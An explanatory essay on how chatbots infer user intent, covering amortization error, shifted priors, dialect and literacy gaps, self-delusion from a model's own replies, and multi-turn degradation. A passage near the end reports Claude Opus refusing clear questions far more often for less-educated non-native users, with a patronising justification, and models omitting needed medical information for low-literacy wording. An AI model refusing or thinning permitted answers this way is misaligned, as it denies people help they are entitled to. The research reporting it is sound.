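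On average, the transformers came very close to this reference, but their error was concentrated in a few inputs near the boundary between the two labels. With 64 rows of context, a tenth of the inputs accounted for 60–66% of the error, and with 1,024 rows or more, for over 80%. The sampling chains also disagreed most near the boundary, so the reference is less reliable there, although the transformers' total error was several times larger than the reference's.

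Changing how often each table size occurred in training gave mixed evidence that rarity causes error. One transformer trained on tables of all sizes equally often, and another trained mainly on small tables. With 4,096 rows of context, the first was 5.5 times as far from the reference as a single sampling chain was, and the second was 11 times as far, which is consistent with rarity causing error. But the second was also further off with 64 rows (3.0 times against 1.7), and rarity can't explain that difference because the second had trained on more tables of that size than the first had.

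In a better test, the researchers multiplied the numbers in the tables by 1.5, 2 or 3. These inputs were unlikely in training, but the researchers could still calculate the right predictions because the prior over labelling rules hadn't changed. With 64 or more rows of context, the gap between the transformer and the reference grew as the inputs became more extreme.

With normal inputs and at least 64 rows of context, the transformer was neither overconfident nor underconfident on average, so a standard check of its probabilities would not have revealed the errors on individual inputs. Similarly, a chatbot could produce corrections, rewrites and fact checks in the right overall proportions while giving many of them to the wrong people.

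### Disagreement as a warning sign

No reference exists for realistic priors, so Hülskamp and colleagues trained several copies of a network with different starting weights and different data. They counted how often two copies made different top predictions on real tables.

More training data greatly reduced the error that comes from a limited sample, but it reduced disagreement between copies of a model much less. Extra data helped only a little beyond about 10,000 training datasets, with copies of TabICLv2 still disagreeing on 7.6% of predictions, down from 9.1%. For a simpler network, the rate fell from 6.7% to 3.7%. Increasing TabICLv2 from 1.5 million to 9 million weights lowered its rate from 7.5% to 5.9%.

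Two copies that make different predictions can't both match exact inference. Suppose one copy gives a fact check a probability of 0.1 after "the dates are wrong", and another gives it 0.95. Their average error is 1.02 nats. Averaging their predictions gives a probability of 0.525 and reduces the error to 0.47 nats. Hülskamp and colleagues prove that the averaged prediction never has a higher expected loss than the copies have on average. In their tests, averaging four or eight copies improved a score based on log loss by 1.7–3.1%. But if both copies had given a probability of 0.1, comparing them would not have revealed the mistake.

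The gains from averaging were concentrated in a few inputs. Hülskamp and colleagues think these inputs are probably rare under the training prior, which would explain why more data and larger networks helped so little. They did not test this explanation directly.

These measurements all come from tabular networks. The three-part split follows from log loss, so it also applies to language models, but the numbers do not carry over. The tabular networks had an almost unlimited supply of examples from a known prior. Instruction tuning has far fewer examples, so it may leave larger errors on rare requests. Disagreement between models would probably also be a weaker warning sign for chatbots, because copies tuned from the same pretrained model inherit the same misreadings and may agree when they are wrong. Comparing models with separate pretraining would be more informative.

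### Solving tasks that never occurred in training

Average loss alone gives no reason to expect networks to succeed on tasks absent from training, but they sometimes do. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) found that a transformer's success on new tasks depended on how many different tasks it had trained on. Each task was a list of eight numbers that turned inputs into an output, with some noise added. They trained the transformer on a fixed set of tasks drawn from a normal distribution, then tested it on new tasks from the same distribution, with up to 16 examples to work from.

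With up to 64 training tasks, the transformer performed like a Bayesian predictor whose prior contained only those tasks, and it did badly on new ones. With more training tasks, its performance moved towards that of a Bayesian predictor whose prior was the whole bell curve of possible tasks.

With up to 2¹⁴ (16,384) training tasks, training on more sequences from the same tasks brought the transformer closer to the predictor with the restricted prior, but with 2¹⁵ (32,768) or more, it made the transformer better at new tasks.

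The transformers that did well on new tasks had a higher training loss than the best possible predictor. Matching exact inference over the training tasks would have lowered this loss, but exact inference would have given every new task a prior probability of zero. Success on new tasks therefore required some amortization error, so a developer shouldn't assume that reducing this error always makes a model more useful.

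The new tasks were not very unusual, though, because they were drawn from the same normal distribution as the old ones. Correcting dates may be similarly familiar to a chatbot that has learned to correct names and figures, but a word with a private meaning inside one company has no such similarity to what the chatbot has learned. Raventós and colleagues also note that it is unclear how to divide language data into tasks and count them, so the threshold has no obvious equivalent for instruction tuning.

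### Familiar tasks with unfamiliar instructions

Sometimes a model has learned the task, but its training data never paired the task with the user's wording. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, give the example of "revert", which can mean "reply" in Indian English but usually means "undo" in programming. If a model had learned that "revert" has zero probability when someone wants a reply, Bayes' rule would keep the probability of that intent at zero, however many examples the user added. Tong and colleagues call such an instruction *unsupported*. They suggest that an extremely rare instruction can have the same effect, since it may appear too seldom in training for the model to learn what it means.

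Their theory replaces the zero with a finite penalty, estimated by moving smoothly from a familiar instruction to the unfamiliar one. Accumulated evidence from examples can then outweigh the penalty, as in Xie and colleagues' proof. Suppose two tasks are equally probable at first, and the wording counts against the right one by 4 nats. If each example counts in its favour by 0.5 nats, the tasks are level after 8 examples. But if each example also has its own misleading label, with a penalty of 0.6 nats, each one adds a net 0.1 nats against the right task, and more examples only widen the gap. The finite penalty is an assumption, because the training data can't determine how a model will treat a pairing it never saw.

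Tong and colleagues tested the idea on Qwen3-235B-A22B with examples of addition that used the wrong symbol. When every example used × in place of +, the effect of each extra example on the model's probabilities for the correct digits gradually shrank. When the symbol varied among ×, ÷ and −, the probabilities still fluctuated after nearly 50 examples. The test used a single sum, and nobody knows how often such notation appeared in the model's training data.

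The choice of examples also matters. "Japan → Tokyo, France → Paris" could mean capitals or largest cities, while "Australia → Sydney" rules out capitals. In a task that matched countries with sports, Qwen3-235B-A22B answered 60% of questions correctly after eight examples that clearly indicated one rule, and 20% after eight ambiguous ones. For the editing request, a before-and-after pair in which only a date changes would help much more than one in which the grammar also changes. But most people who ask for an edit include no examples, so the model has to infer what they want from the wording alone.

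### Spending more computation on the request

A model that reasons before answering might correct a bad first reading. For example, it could infer that someone who wanted only grammar corrections would have little reason to mention dates. It could also break an unfamiliar request into familiar steps, such as finding each date, checking it and changing only the wrong ones. This only helps if the model can do each step. Tong and colleagues gave a small model a plan for adding seven-digit numbers, but the plan relied on operations the model hadn't practised, and it did worse than when it answered directly.

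Older results suggested that reasoning might help models with rare tasks. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) found that language models did substantially better on the common version of each of seven tasks, such as decoding a letter-shifting code, than on a rare version. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (2024) tested OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1. On an acronym task, o1 scored 100% on the common version and 99.9% on the rare one, but it used far more tokens on the rare one. On the letter-shifting code, a gap remained when the text itself was less probable. These tasks test whether a model can carry out a rare procedure, which is easier to check than whether it has understood an unusual request.

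In *Inverse IFEval*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) tested models on requests that conflict with habits learned in instruction tuning. They noticed that people who write training responses tend to follow standard formats and give correct, polished answers. Their 1,012 questions ask for the opposite, such as ten pieces of advice with no list and no paragraph breaks, or answers that are deliberately wrong. On the English half, the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B scored 54.2 out of 100, and the version that answers directly scored 40.3. The direct version ranked 5th on a test of conventional instructions but 15th on this one.

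The reasoning version did not do better on every kind of request. On questions that offered only wrong answers, where the model was supposed to point this out, it scored 5.9 and the direct version scored 34.8. The two are separate models, so differences in training may explain part of the results. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, found a related problem with altered versions of well-known puzzles and maths problems. Reasoning models often overrode a clearly stated condition and solved the familiar version instead.

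Newer experiments switch reasoning on and off in the same model, which removes the difference in training. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) did this with five Qwen3 models on 541 prompts with checkable requirements, such as a word count or a ban on commas. Reasoning lowered the share of prompts on which a model met every requirement by 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points. The net change was small, but 10–20% of prompts switched between success and failure, some in each direction. Reasoning helped with requirements that involved counting or organizing the whole response, and hurt when one stray word or punctuation mark was enough to fail. Much of the harm disappeared when Senthil Kumar compared answers of similar length. These prompts state their requirements openly, so the results are mostly about carrying out instructions.

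Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entertain, then Cancel*, studied how reasoning affects models' interpretation of language. If someone says "some boys play", listeners usually conclude that not all of them do, because otherwise the speaker would have said "all". The blue-square example relies on the same kind of inference. Reasoning made 30 of 40 open models less likely to draw this conclusion or the similar one that "or" means "not both". In GPT-5, more reasoning lowered the rate for "some" by 20.6 points. It had the opposite effect in DeepSeek-V4, and in Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one answer format but not in another.

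Reasoning did improve interpretations that depend on context. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose by 10.7 points on figurative language and 17.5 points on one set of indirect answers. A request like "the dates are wrong" seems closer to these cases, since its meaning depends on why the person mentioned the dates. But reasoning can also lead a model away from a sensible interpretation. When Kou and colleagues interrupted the reasoning early in tests of the word "some", the models often gave the everyday interpretation, which they later replaced with the strictly logical one.

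None of these studies compares a model's reading of unusual requests with an exact posterior. The test suggested earlier, against users' stated intents, could make this comparison if researchers ran the same model with and without reasoning. If reasoning corrects amortization error, it should help most with clear but rare wordings like the one about dates. It should help little when people type only "fix this paragraph" and want the facts corrected, because their words don't reveal that intent.

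Reasoning about every request would be slow and expensive, so some models select which requests to reason about. *Inverse IFEval* tested one such model, ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6, with reasoning always on, always off, and selected by the model. It did best with reasoning always on. On the Chinese questions, it did worse when it selected for itself than with reasoning off. A model that misclassifies an unusual request as a familiar one may also skip the reasoning that the request needs.

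## Users who differ from the training population

An intent that is rare among all users can be the most common one in a particular workplace. Suppose that in a newsroom, 60% of the people who paste in a paragraph want the facts corrected, 20% want only the grammar corrected and 20% want a rewrite. A model trained on the general population, where only 10% want the facts corrected, will often give the newsroom's users the wrong edit, even if it learned that population perfectly. Users who want the same things as everyone else but ask for them in different words present a different problem.

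### A different mix of intents

Suppose first that newsroom staff choose their words as other people do, so the probability of typing "fix this paragraph" is still 0.6 for someone who wants grammar fixed, 0.3 for style and 0.2 for facts. Multiplying these by the newsroom's priors gives 0.12, 0.06 and 0.12. Dividing each by their sum, 0.30, gives the correct posterior of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4.

The network receives the same three words as before, so it still outputs 0.682, 0.273 and 0.045. If each intent has its own response, the KL divergence from the correct answer is about 0.59 nats, more than eight times the loss from ignoring the wording in the original population. Training could not have removed this loss, which is a form of what Hülskamp and colleagues call prior error.

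With the payoffs used earlier, a grammar correction is still the best guess in the newsroom, but only just (0.46 against 0.44 for a fact correction). The value of asking which edit the user wants changes more, rising from 0.236 to 0.54. If answering a question lowers the user's payoff by 0.3, a model with the old prior would guess when it should ask.

The repair is simple if someone knows both priors. By Bayes' rule, the old posterior is

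P_old(z) × P(x | z) ÷ P_old(x)

Multiplying this by P_new(z) ÷ P_old(z) replaces the old prior with the new one. The remaining P_old(x) is the same for every intent, so rescaling the results to sum to one removes it.

| Intent | Network's output | New prior ÷ old prior | Product | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar only (G) | 0.682 | 0.4 | 0.273 | 0.4 |
| Rewrite for style (S) | 0.273 | 0.5 | 0.136 | 0.2 |
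| Correct the facts (F) | 0.045 | 6 | 0.273 | 0.4 |

This method doesn't require the likelihoods, but it magnifies errors on rare intents. Suppose the network had learned probabilities of 0.70, 0.28 and 0.02. That error adds only 0.012 nats to the loss in the original population, so training would do little to correct it. After reweighting for the newsroom, the probability of the facts intent would be 0.22 instead of 0.4.

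### A different way of wording requests

Another group has the original priors (0.5, 0.4 and 0.1), but its members mostly say "fix" when something is untrue. The probability that they type "fix this paragraph" is 0.2 if they want grammar, 0.3 for style and 0.6 for facts. The products are 0.10, 0.12 and 0.06, and the posterior is 0.357, 0.429 and 0.214. A style rewrite is now the most probable intent, but the network's output is the same as before, which results in a loss of 0.30 nats.

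Reweighting the priors doesn't help because they haven't changed, so every ratio is 1. The correct factors are the ratios of the new wording probabilities to the old ones. These are 1/3, 1 and 3, and they apply only to this phrase.

A developer could get the right answer for "fix this paragraph" by using false priors of 0.192, 0.462 and 0.346, but those priors would give wrong answers for other requests. Suppose all users say "improve this paragraph" with probabilities of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.1 under the three intents. The false priors would then raise the posterior for the facts intent from the correct 0.045 to 0.145. One set of corrections is enough when the mix of intents changes, but a change in wording can require a different set for every phrase.

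### Correcting a prior that nobody wrote down

In an explicit Bayesian calculation, someone can change the prior probability of an intent from 0.1 to 0.6. An instruction-tuned network has no such number to edit. *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (Zhu, Oermann and Cho, 2026) describes the prior of an ordinary in-context learner as "baked into" its weights. A developer could instead sample many responses, sort them into corrections, rewrites and fact checks, and reweight each group. But this requires the training prior, which nobody recorded, and reward training may already have changed the proportions of the groups.

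The practical alternative is to give the model evidence about the population. A developer can write a *system prompt*, a set of instructions placed before the conversation, which says that the users work in a newsroom. Call this prompt c. If the wording of a request depends only on the intent, then

P(z | x, c) is proportional to P(z) × P(c | z) × P(x | z)

and P(c | z) is itself proportional to P(z | c) ÷ P(z). These are the factors 0.4, 0.5 and 6 from the table, so a sentence about the newsroom can do the same work as reweighting.

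But the network needs to have learned those factors. It could learn them from training examples that pair newsroom prompts with the edits newsroom staff wanted. Without such examples, it has to generalise from whatever else it has learned about journalists. The models that Nguyen and colleagues tested also used descriptions far too little when answering without written-out reasoning.

Statisticians can train a network to handle different priors. *BayesFlow 2* (Kühmichel, Olischläger and colleagues, 2026) presents a software library for amortized inference in which a network can take a description of the prior, such as its width, as an extra input. The network trains on many priors, and the user can then change the description without retraining it.

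### Inferring the prior from other people's tasks

Zhu and colleagues give the network examples from the population instead of a description of it. They trained a small transformer on sequences of 21 datasets. Each dataset comes from a different task, but all the tasks in a sequence come from the same prior. The network learns about that prior from the first 20 datasets and then makes predictions for the last one. The prior changes between sequences, so the network can't rely on a single prior stored in its weights.

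In the newsroom, the equivalent would be a record of what 20 earlier users wanted: 4 grammar corrections, 4 rewrites and 12 fact corrections. How far the model should move from the general population's proportions toward this record depends on how much workplaces vary. If it gives the general proportions the weight of 10 earlier users (5, 4 and 1), the combined counts are 9, 8 and 13 out of 30. With these as the prior, the posterior after "fix this paragraph" is 0.519 for grammar, 0.231 for a rewrite and 0.25 for facts. The probability of the facts intent rises from 0.045 to 0.25, more than halfway to the correct 0.4.

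The record shows what colleagues tend to want, which is different from what this user wants. A model that treated all 20 requests as the current user's own would become far too confident. Zhu et al. checked for this mistake by keeping the final dataset fixed and changing the earlier ones. The network's predictions were much closer to the correct Bayesian calculation than to one that treated all the data as a single task.

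On tasks with familiar priors, the network nearly matched an explicit Bayesian program that had to infer the prior from the same datasets. A network without the earlier datasets did worse. On a yes-or-no prediction task, the difference mattered with 5 examples from the final task but disappeared with 20. Knowing the population helps most when someone types one short request, because the request provides very little evidence.

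The method fails when the prior is too unfamiliar. Zhu and colleagues tested priors that produced extreme tasks increasingly often. A network trained only on mild priors handled moderately extreme ones but failed on more extreme ones, at almost the same point as a Bayesian program with the same restricted assumptions.

Examples from the population can also make predictions worse. In a test with real temperature records, adding two datasets from the same region improved the log loss from −2.02 to −2.33 when training covered the whole year. (Log loss can be negative for continuous quantities.) When the network trained on the first half of the year and predicted the second half, adding them worsened the loss from −0.39 to 7.13, because the network had learned a relationship between the datasets that no longer held.

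### Asking a new user

A user can also differ from their colleagues, and a few questions may reveal how. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li et al., 2026) gives the example of a physical therapist and a patient who both ask how to treat back pain. The therapist wants clinical detail and the patient wants plain advice, but neither says so.

The CAPE system first learns from many complete preference profiles which preferences tend to go together. It then asks a new user a question, updates its estimates of their preferences with Bayes' rule, and uses those estimates to choose the next question. An answer also changes the estimates for preferences the system never asks about. If someone rejects a conversational tone, for instance, the system raises the probability that they want formal definitions. After five questions, it passes the predicted preferences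 to a language model, which writes the response.

Bose and colleagues scored responses on a scale where 0 is a generic response and 100 is one written with full knowledge of the user's preferences. Across medical, mathematical, commonsense and social questions, CAPE averaged 80.8, using a belief model with only about 12,000 parameters. An 8-billion-parameter language model trained by reinforcement learning to ask questions averaged 68.5. The larger model often asked the same questions whatever the user answered, and on the mathematics problems it always did.

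Much of CAPE's score came from information about the population. A system that asked nothing and assumed average preferences scored 75.5, so the five questions added only about 5 points. Assuming average preferences must serve some individuals badly, and may also contribute to failed conversations. CAPE's information about preferences came from the same kind of simulated users that it later questioned, so a newsroom with different habits would need its own profiles. Real people may also answer less consistently than simulated ones.

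### Amortized estimators on unfamiliar data

The previous discussion assumed that the network computes the correct posterior for the training population, but it may not do so on unfamiliar data. Kühmichel and colleagues compare amortized inference with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a method that draws random samples from the posterior using a stated prior and likelihood. Once the sampler has converged, it returns the posterior of the assumed model, even if the assumptions are wrong. An amortized network's output can differ from that posterior and may not correspond to any Bayesian update. Reweighting the priors would then start from an incorrect posterior.

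Schmitt, Bürkner and colleagues (2024) measured this drift in *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks*. They trained a network to infer five hidden quantities, such as how cautious a person is, from reaction times in simple decisions. They then contaminated 10% of the test reaction times with responses that the training simulations never produced. The table shows the median distance between the network's posterior and an exact sampler's, where 0 means the two are identical.

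| Test data | Distance from the exact sampler |
|---|---|
| Same as in training | 0.25 |
| 10% very slow responses | 0.55 |
| 10% fast guesses and slow responses | 1.90 |
| 10% fast guesses | 2.66 |

The sampler also wrongly assumed that there was no contamination, so the distance measures only the network's drift. Schmitt and colleagues warn that the resulting posteriors can look reasonable, so the network's confidence is a poor warning sign.

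They proposed comparing the network's internal summaries of new data with its summaries of training data. In a simpler problem, they changed the prior and the likelihood separately, a division that *Does Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Improve the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference?* (2025) also uses. A two-number summary revealed changes in the prior but missed changes in the noise. A four-number summary revealed both, but changes in the noise then harmed the network's estimates more.

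For a chatbot, no such check could flag a single "fix this paragraph" from a newsroom, because the request looks normal. A collection of requests would be more informative. In the original population, 44 out of 100 editing requests use this phrase, compared with 30 in the newsroom, and chance would produce a drop that large less than 1% of the time. But the group that uses "fix" for factual mistakes would type the phrase 28 times out of 100, so the developer couldn't tell from the count which kind of change had occurred and would also have to find out what some of the users wanted.

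Mishra, Habermann and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data*, showed how to reduce drift using data whose hidden causes are unknown. Their method relies on the prior times the likelihood, divided by the posterior, being the same for every possible cause. In the original editing example, 0.30 ÷ 0.682, 0.12 ÷ 0.273 and 0.02 ÷ 0.045 all equal 0.44, apart from rounding. If a network output 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 instead, the results would be 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1. Training can penalise these differences without a label for the request's intent.

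In a test with ten unknown averages, a standard network failed completely on data two units from the centre of its training data. With the added penalty, the network stayed close to the exact posterior even further from that centre, and as few as four unlabelled observations clearly improved the results. In another test, on air traffic from 15 European countries to the United States, the standard network was highly inaccurate for many countries. After training with the penalty on real data from eight of them, it agreed closely with an exact sampler for all but one country.

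This method needs a prior and a likelihood, which instruction tuning doesn't provide. When Mishra and colleagues had a second network learn the likelihood, the gains were smaller. If both networks learned only from the penalty, they could satisfy it without using the data, by making the posterior equal to the prior and the likelihood constant. The method also trains the network toward the posterior of the assumed model. In the newsroom, it would return a drifting network to 0.682, 0.273 and 0.045, and someone would still have to correct the prior.

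### Dialects and unfamiliar language

People who speak another dialect, write in a second language or have less education may word requests in ways that are rare in training data. Models often work less well for them, and wrong inferences about intent are one possible reason. A model may also be less capable in the language, or it may infer the intent correctly and still give a poorer answer.

The clearest case of weak language skill involves the dialect of Mainz, Germany. In *Meenz bleibt Meenz, but Large Language Models Do Not Speak Its Dialect* (2026), models correctly defined 4.24% of dialect words on average, and the best model defined 6.27%. The same models defined 86.89% of English words correctly. Better priors over intents wouldn't help here, because the models don't know what most of the dialect words mean.

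Differences within English are smaller but substantial. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) took questions that models answered correctly in standard American English and converted them into other dialects. For Singaporean and African American English, accuracy fell by 5–16 percentage points on one test and 7–20 on another. Using only questions that a model had answered correctly exaggerates the fall, because some of those answers were lucky. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) also found drops for African American English, averaging 15.5% on social science questions and 18.2% on humanities questions.

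These models are now old, and the tests provide little evidence about ambiguous requests. Everyone who asks a multiple-choice question wants the right answer, so the lower scores reflect trouble with the text rather than wrong guesses about what the person wants.

*Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) points out that a model's comprehension is hard to separate from its production, since it interprets the context and generates the reply in the same pass. To separate them at least partly, researchers could collect requests from several groups, ask the writers what they wanted, and give a model each request both alone and with the intent spelled out in standard English. If spelling out the intent closed the performance gap between groups, the model had been misreading intent. If the gap remained, the model was probably worse at working with some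 groups' text. People from each writer's community could also guess the intents, to show how many requests were ambiguous even to them.

*Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (Kunievsky and Evans, 2025) measures how much of the variation in a model's answers comes from intent and how much from phrasing. Kunievsky and Evans wrote 24 estimation questions, made 12 versions of each by changing details such as a person's income, and phrased every version in 10 ways. Changes in intent explained about 20% of the variation for two small Llama models and about 50% for three larger models. The larger models also responded more to phrasing. Kunievsky and Evans note that sensitivity to phrasing can disadvantage people whose dialect or education affects how they write, but they didn't test this on real groups.

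Their standard, that requests with the same intent should get the same distribution of answers, suits clear questions like these but not ambiguous ones. A good Bayesian listener should respond differently to "fix this paragraph" and "make this read better", even when both people want a rewrite.

### Second-language writers and less-educated users

*Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) is a large test of second-language English that includes editing requests. The researchers had a model translate real Chinese requests into English at different levels of fluency. People who checked a sample gave the translations 4.13 out of 5 for preserving meaning. The researchers then collected responses from 34 open models. For each aspect of fluency, such as vocabulary or spelling and punctuation, one more point on a four-point scale was associated with a response 0.04 to 0.14 points better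 on a five-point scale. For comparison, a model ten times larger gained about 0.21 points.

The models rarely copied spelling and grammar mistakes into their responses, but they did tend to match a request's weaker organisation and plainer vocabulary. A model might do this because it takes the style of a request as evidence of the style the user wants. That inference would often be wrong for someone who asks for help because their English is limited.

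Misread intent may also explain part of the lower quality, but missing information may too. One aspect of fluency is how fully a request develops its ideas. A less developed request may contain less information about what the user wants, and even exact inference would do worse with less information. The study also used machine translations, so it doesn't directly show how models respond to real learners.

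Models can also adapt too much to what they infer about a user. *MIRA* (2026) asked medical questions in wording that suggested either high or low health literacy. The sampled answers were accurate in both cases, but those to low-literacy wording left out more of the information needed to judge the situation and decide what to do next. The paper suggests that models infer low expertise and then simplify the medical content along with the language. *DischargeSim* (2025) found a somewhat different pattern in conversations between models and simulated patients. Patients with high health literacy got better responses on most measures, but accuracy and completeness were about the same across literacy levels.

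In an older experiment, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024, *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*) ruled out wording as an explanation by giving models identical multiple-choice questions after short biographies of different users. On a test of common misconceptions, all three models were less accurate when the biography described someone with less education or a non-native speaker of English. Claude Opus refused to answer almost 11% of the time for less-educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% without a biography. One of its responses included the claim that the question seemed to lie outside the user's life experience in a small village.

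The models received the same clear question each time, so ambiguity in the question does not explain the result. These models are old, but the result shows a risk in giving a model information about its users. Such information can correct the prior over intents, as a sentence about a newsroom can, but mentioning someone's schooling can lead the model to withhold an answer it could otherwise give.

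A newer model showed a much smaller difference when only the wording changed. Jin, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Privilege in Large Language Models*, rewrote medical exam questions in several styles and gave them to GPT-5.4-mini. It got 82.4% right when the questions were written in the style of someone with low literacy, and 83.4% when the original questions came with expert instructions on how to reason. This was the only statistically significant difference between styles.

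Jin and colleagues then had a language model rewrite every request into a clear standard form before GPT-5.4-mini answered it, and no significant differences remained. This works well for exam questions, which contain all the information needed to answer them. With an ambiguous request, the rewriting model has to guess the intent, as Jin and colleagues recognise. If it turned "fix this paragraph" into "correct the grammar in this paragraph", the answering model would receive no indication that the user might have wanted something else.

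## The model's own earlier answers as evidence about intent

Each reply a chatbot gives becomes part of the input for its next one. If it interprets "fix this paragraph" as a request to fix the grammar, its next input will include the grammar edit. The edit contains no new information about what the user wants, because the user didn't write it. A network trained only to predict may still treat the edit as evidence of the user's intent. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call this error *self-delusion*.

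### The prize and the frog

The main example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but the records leave out what the expert knew.

The model predicts the expert well. It first gives each box a probability of one half. Once the expert opens box 1, the model predicts a prize with certainty, which is correct because the expert opens box 1 only when the prize is there.

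Now suppose the model chooses a box itself by sampling from the same probabilities, and picks box 1. The record looks the same as if the expert had picked box 1, so the model again predicts a prize with certainty, although the true chance is one half. It would have been just as certain after picking box 2.

A larger network or more of the same data wouldn't help, because the model already predicts experts perfectly. The log-loss theorem doesn't apply here, because it covers only contexts like those in training, where someone who knew the answer made the choice. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a language model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper. The model guesses "Maxwell" and then continues as if Maxwell were the author, because people who name an author in writing usually know who it is.

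### Observing and intervening

The error comes from confusing *conditioning* on an observation, which means updating on something the world produced, with *intervening*, which means setting it yourself. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) explains the difference with a lawn sprinkler whose use depends on the season. Seeing the sprinkler running can tell you something about the season, but turning it on yourself tells you nothing, because the season no longer determines whether it is running. In symbols, P(season | on) can differ from P(season), but P(season | do(on)) equals P(season).

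A model's own action should count as an intervention if the model chose it without knowing the hidden fact. The expert chose a box based on where the prize was, but the model chose at random. Because the model was equally likely to pick box 1 wherever the prize was, its choice cancels out of Bayes' rule. The result of that choice is still evidence, and finding a frog in box 1 would show that the prize is in box 2.

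Ortega and colleagues also demonstrate the error with five slot machines. The best one pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. A model that treats its own choice as the expert's multiplies the odds that its chosen machine is the best, relative to any other, by 0.6 ÷ 0.1 = 6. If the machine then pays nothing, the odds should fall to a third of what they were before the choice, but the error makes them double instead. In two of three sample runs of 20 rounds, a model that made this error settled on the wrong machine. In three runs where the model treated its choices as interventions, it was mostly playing the best machine by the end.

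### A second turn in the editing example

Suppose that the people who wrote the training responses knew what each user wanted. They edited only the grammar with probability 0.9 if the user wanted that (G), and with probability 0.1 otherwise. After "fix this paragraph", a model gives G a probability of 0.682 and edits only the grammar. If it then reads its own edit as if one of those people had written it, the probability becomes

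0.682 × 0.9 ÷ (0.682 × 0.9 + 0.318 × 0.1) = 0.951

The model has gone from 68% to 95% without learning anything. A second grammar-only edit, read the same way, would take it to 99.4%.

The user's next message is evidence about what they wanted. Suppose that 5% of users who wanted grammar corrections object to a grammar-only edit, and that half of other users do. If the user moves on without objecting, that is weak evidence that they wanted grammar corrections. The model needs its earlier edit in context because a reply like "that's not what I meant" is hard to interpret without it, but only the reply should change the probabilities the model assigns to what the user wanted.

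| What has happened | Probability of G if the edit is an intervention | Probability of G if the edit counts as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The user has typed "fix this paragraph" | 0.682 | 0.682 |
| The model has edited only the grammar | 0.682 | 0.951 |
| The user then moves on without objecting | 0.803 | 0.973 |
| The user objects instead | 0.176 | 0.659 |

After the user objects, correct inference gives the grammar intent a low probability. The self-deluded model still gives it the highest probability, so it may well correct the grammar again.

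How far this applies to real chatbots depends on who wrote their training responses. Labelers who know only the request can't reveal anything more about the user's intent, so their edits should leave the probability at 0.682. A network could still learn to stick with its first guess, though, because a labeler who has read a request one way will probably keep reading it that way. Responses from people who know the intent, like the correct flight recommendations in the earlier experiment, teach a model the right probabilities for its first reply but can cause self-delusion in later ones. The labels that chat formats put on the assistant's messages don't solve this problem, because the well-informed training responses had the same labels.

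Ortega and colleagues propose *counterfactual teaching* as a remedy. The model makes a guess, and an expert who knows the hidden fact then shows what they would have done. The log loss applies to the expert's choice, but the conversation continues from the model's guess. Training therefore includes many of the model's own guesses, right and wrong, and the model learns that they aren't evidence about the hidden fact. This method requires an expert who can respond to whatever the model does, so a fixed set of recorded conversations isn't enough.

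Douglas and colleagues prove that repeatedly retraining a model on its own actions also removes the delusion, and they suggest that training on human preferences has the same effect in chatbots. Their experiments used small transformers playing simple games. Preference training that covers only the first reply would not train a model to interpret its own earlier guesses.

### Requests that arrive in pieces

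*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* reports experiments in which users give their requirements gradually. Researchers split about 600 complete instructions into small pieces called *shards*. One instruction was a maths problem about a boy preparing for a snowball fight. In the first shard, the user asks how long the boy will need. In later shards, the user adds that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, he wants 60, and 2 melt every 15 minutes. A language model simulated the user and revealed at most one shard per message.

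The researchers tested 15 models on six tasks: writing code, querying databases, calling software tools, solving maths problems, captioning tables and summarising documents. When the instructions were split into shards and sent over several messages, scores were on average 39% lower than when the models received the full instruction at once. Models that got all the shards in one message kept 95.1% of their full score, so splitting the instructions had lost little information.

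The models became much less consistent. Scores in their best runs fell by only 16%, but the gap between their best and worst runs more than doubled. They often attempted a full answer too early, made assumptions about missing details, and then relied on that answer when new information arrived. The two reasoning models did no better than the others. Their replies were about a third longer, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions.

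In one variation, the simulated user ended the conversation by restating every shard in a single message. GPT-4o then scored 76.6, compared with 59.1 without the restatement and 90.9 when it got the same list with no earlier conversation. The earlier conversation therefore lowered its score by 14 points even though the user had repeated everything it needed.

Newer models do somewhat better when instructions are split. The Decoder reports in *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* that a retest of models from GPT-5 onward found an average drop of 33%, though some models lost only 10–20% on Python tasks. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested five models on the same six tasks, scoring them from 0 to 1. Splitting the instructions lowered the score by 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna and 0.164 for Grok 4.5, compared with 0.193 for the much older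 GPT-4o.

### Removing the earlier answers

If a model's earlier answers mislead it, removing them should help. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) replaced the model's earlier answers in the split maths problems with a short placeholder, and accuracy partly recovered.

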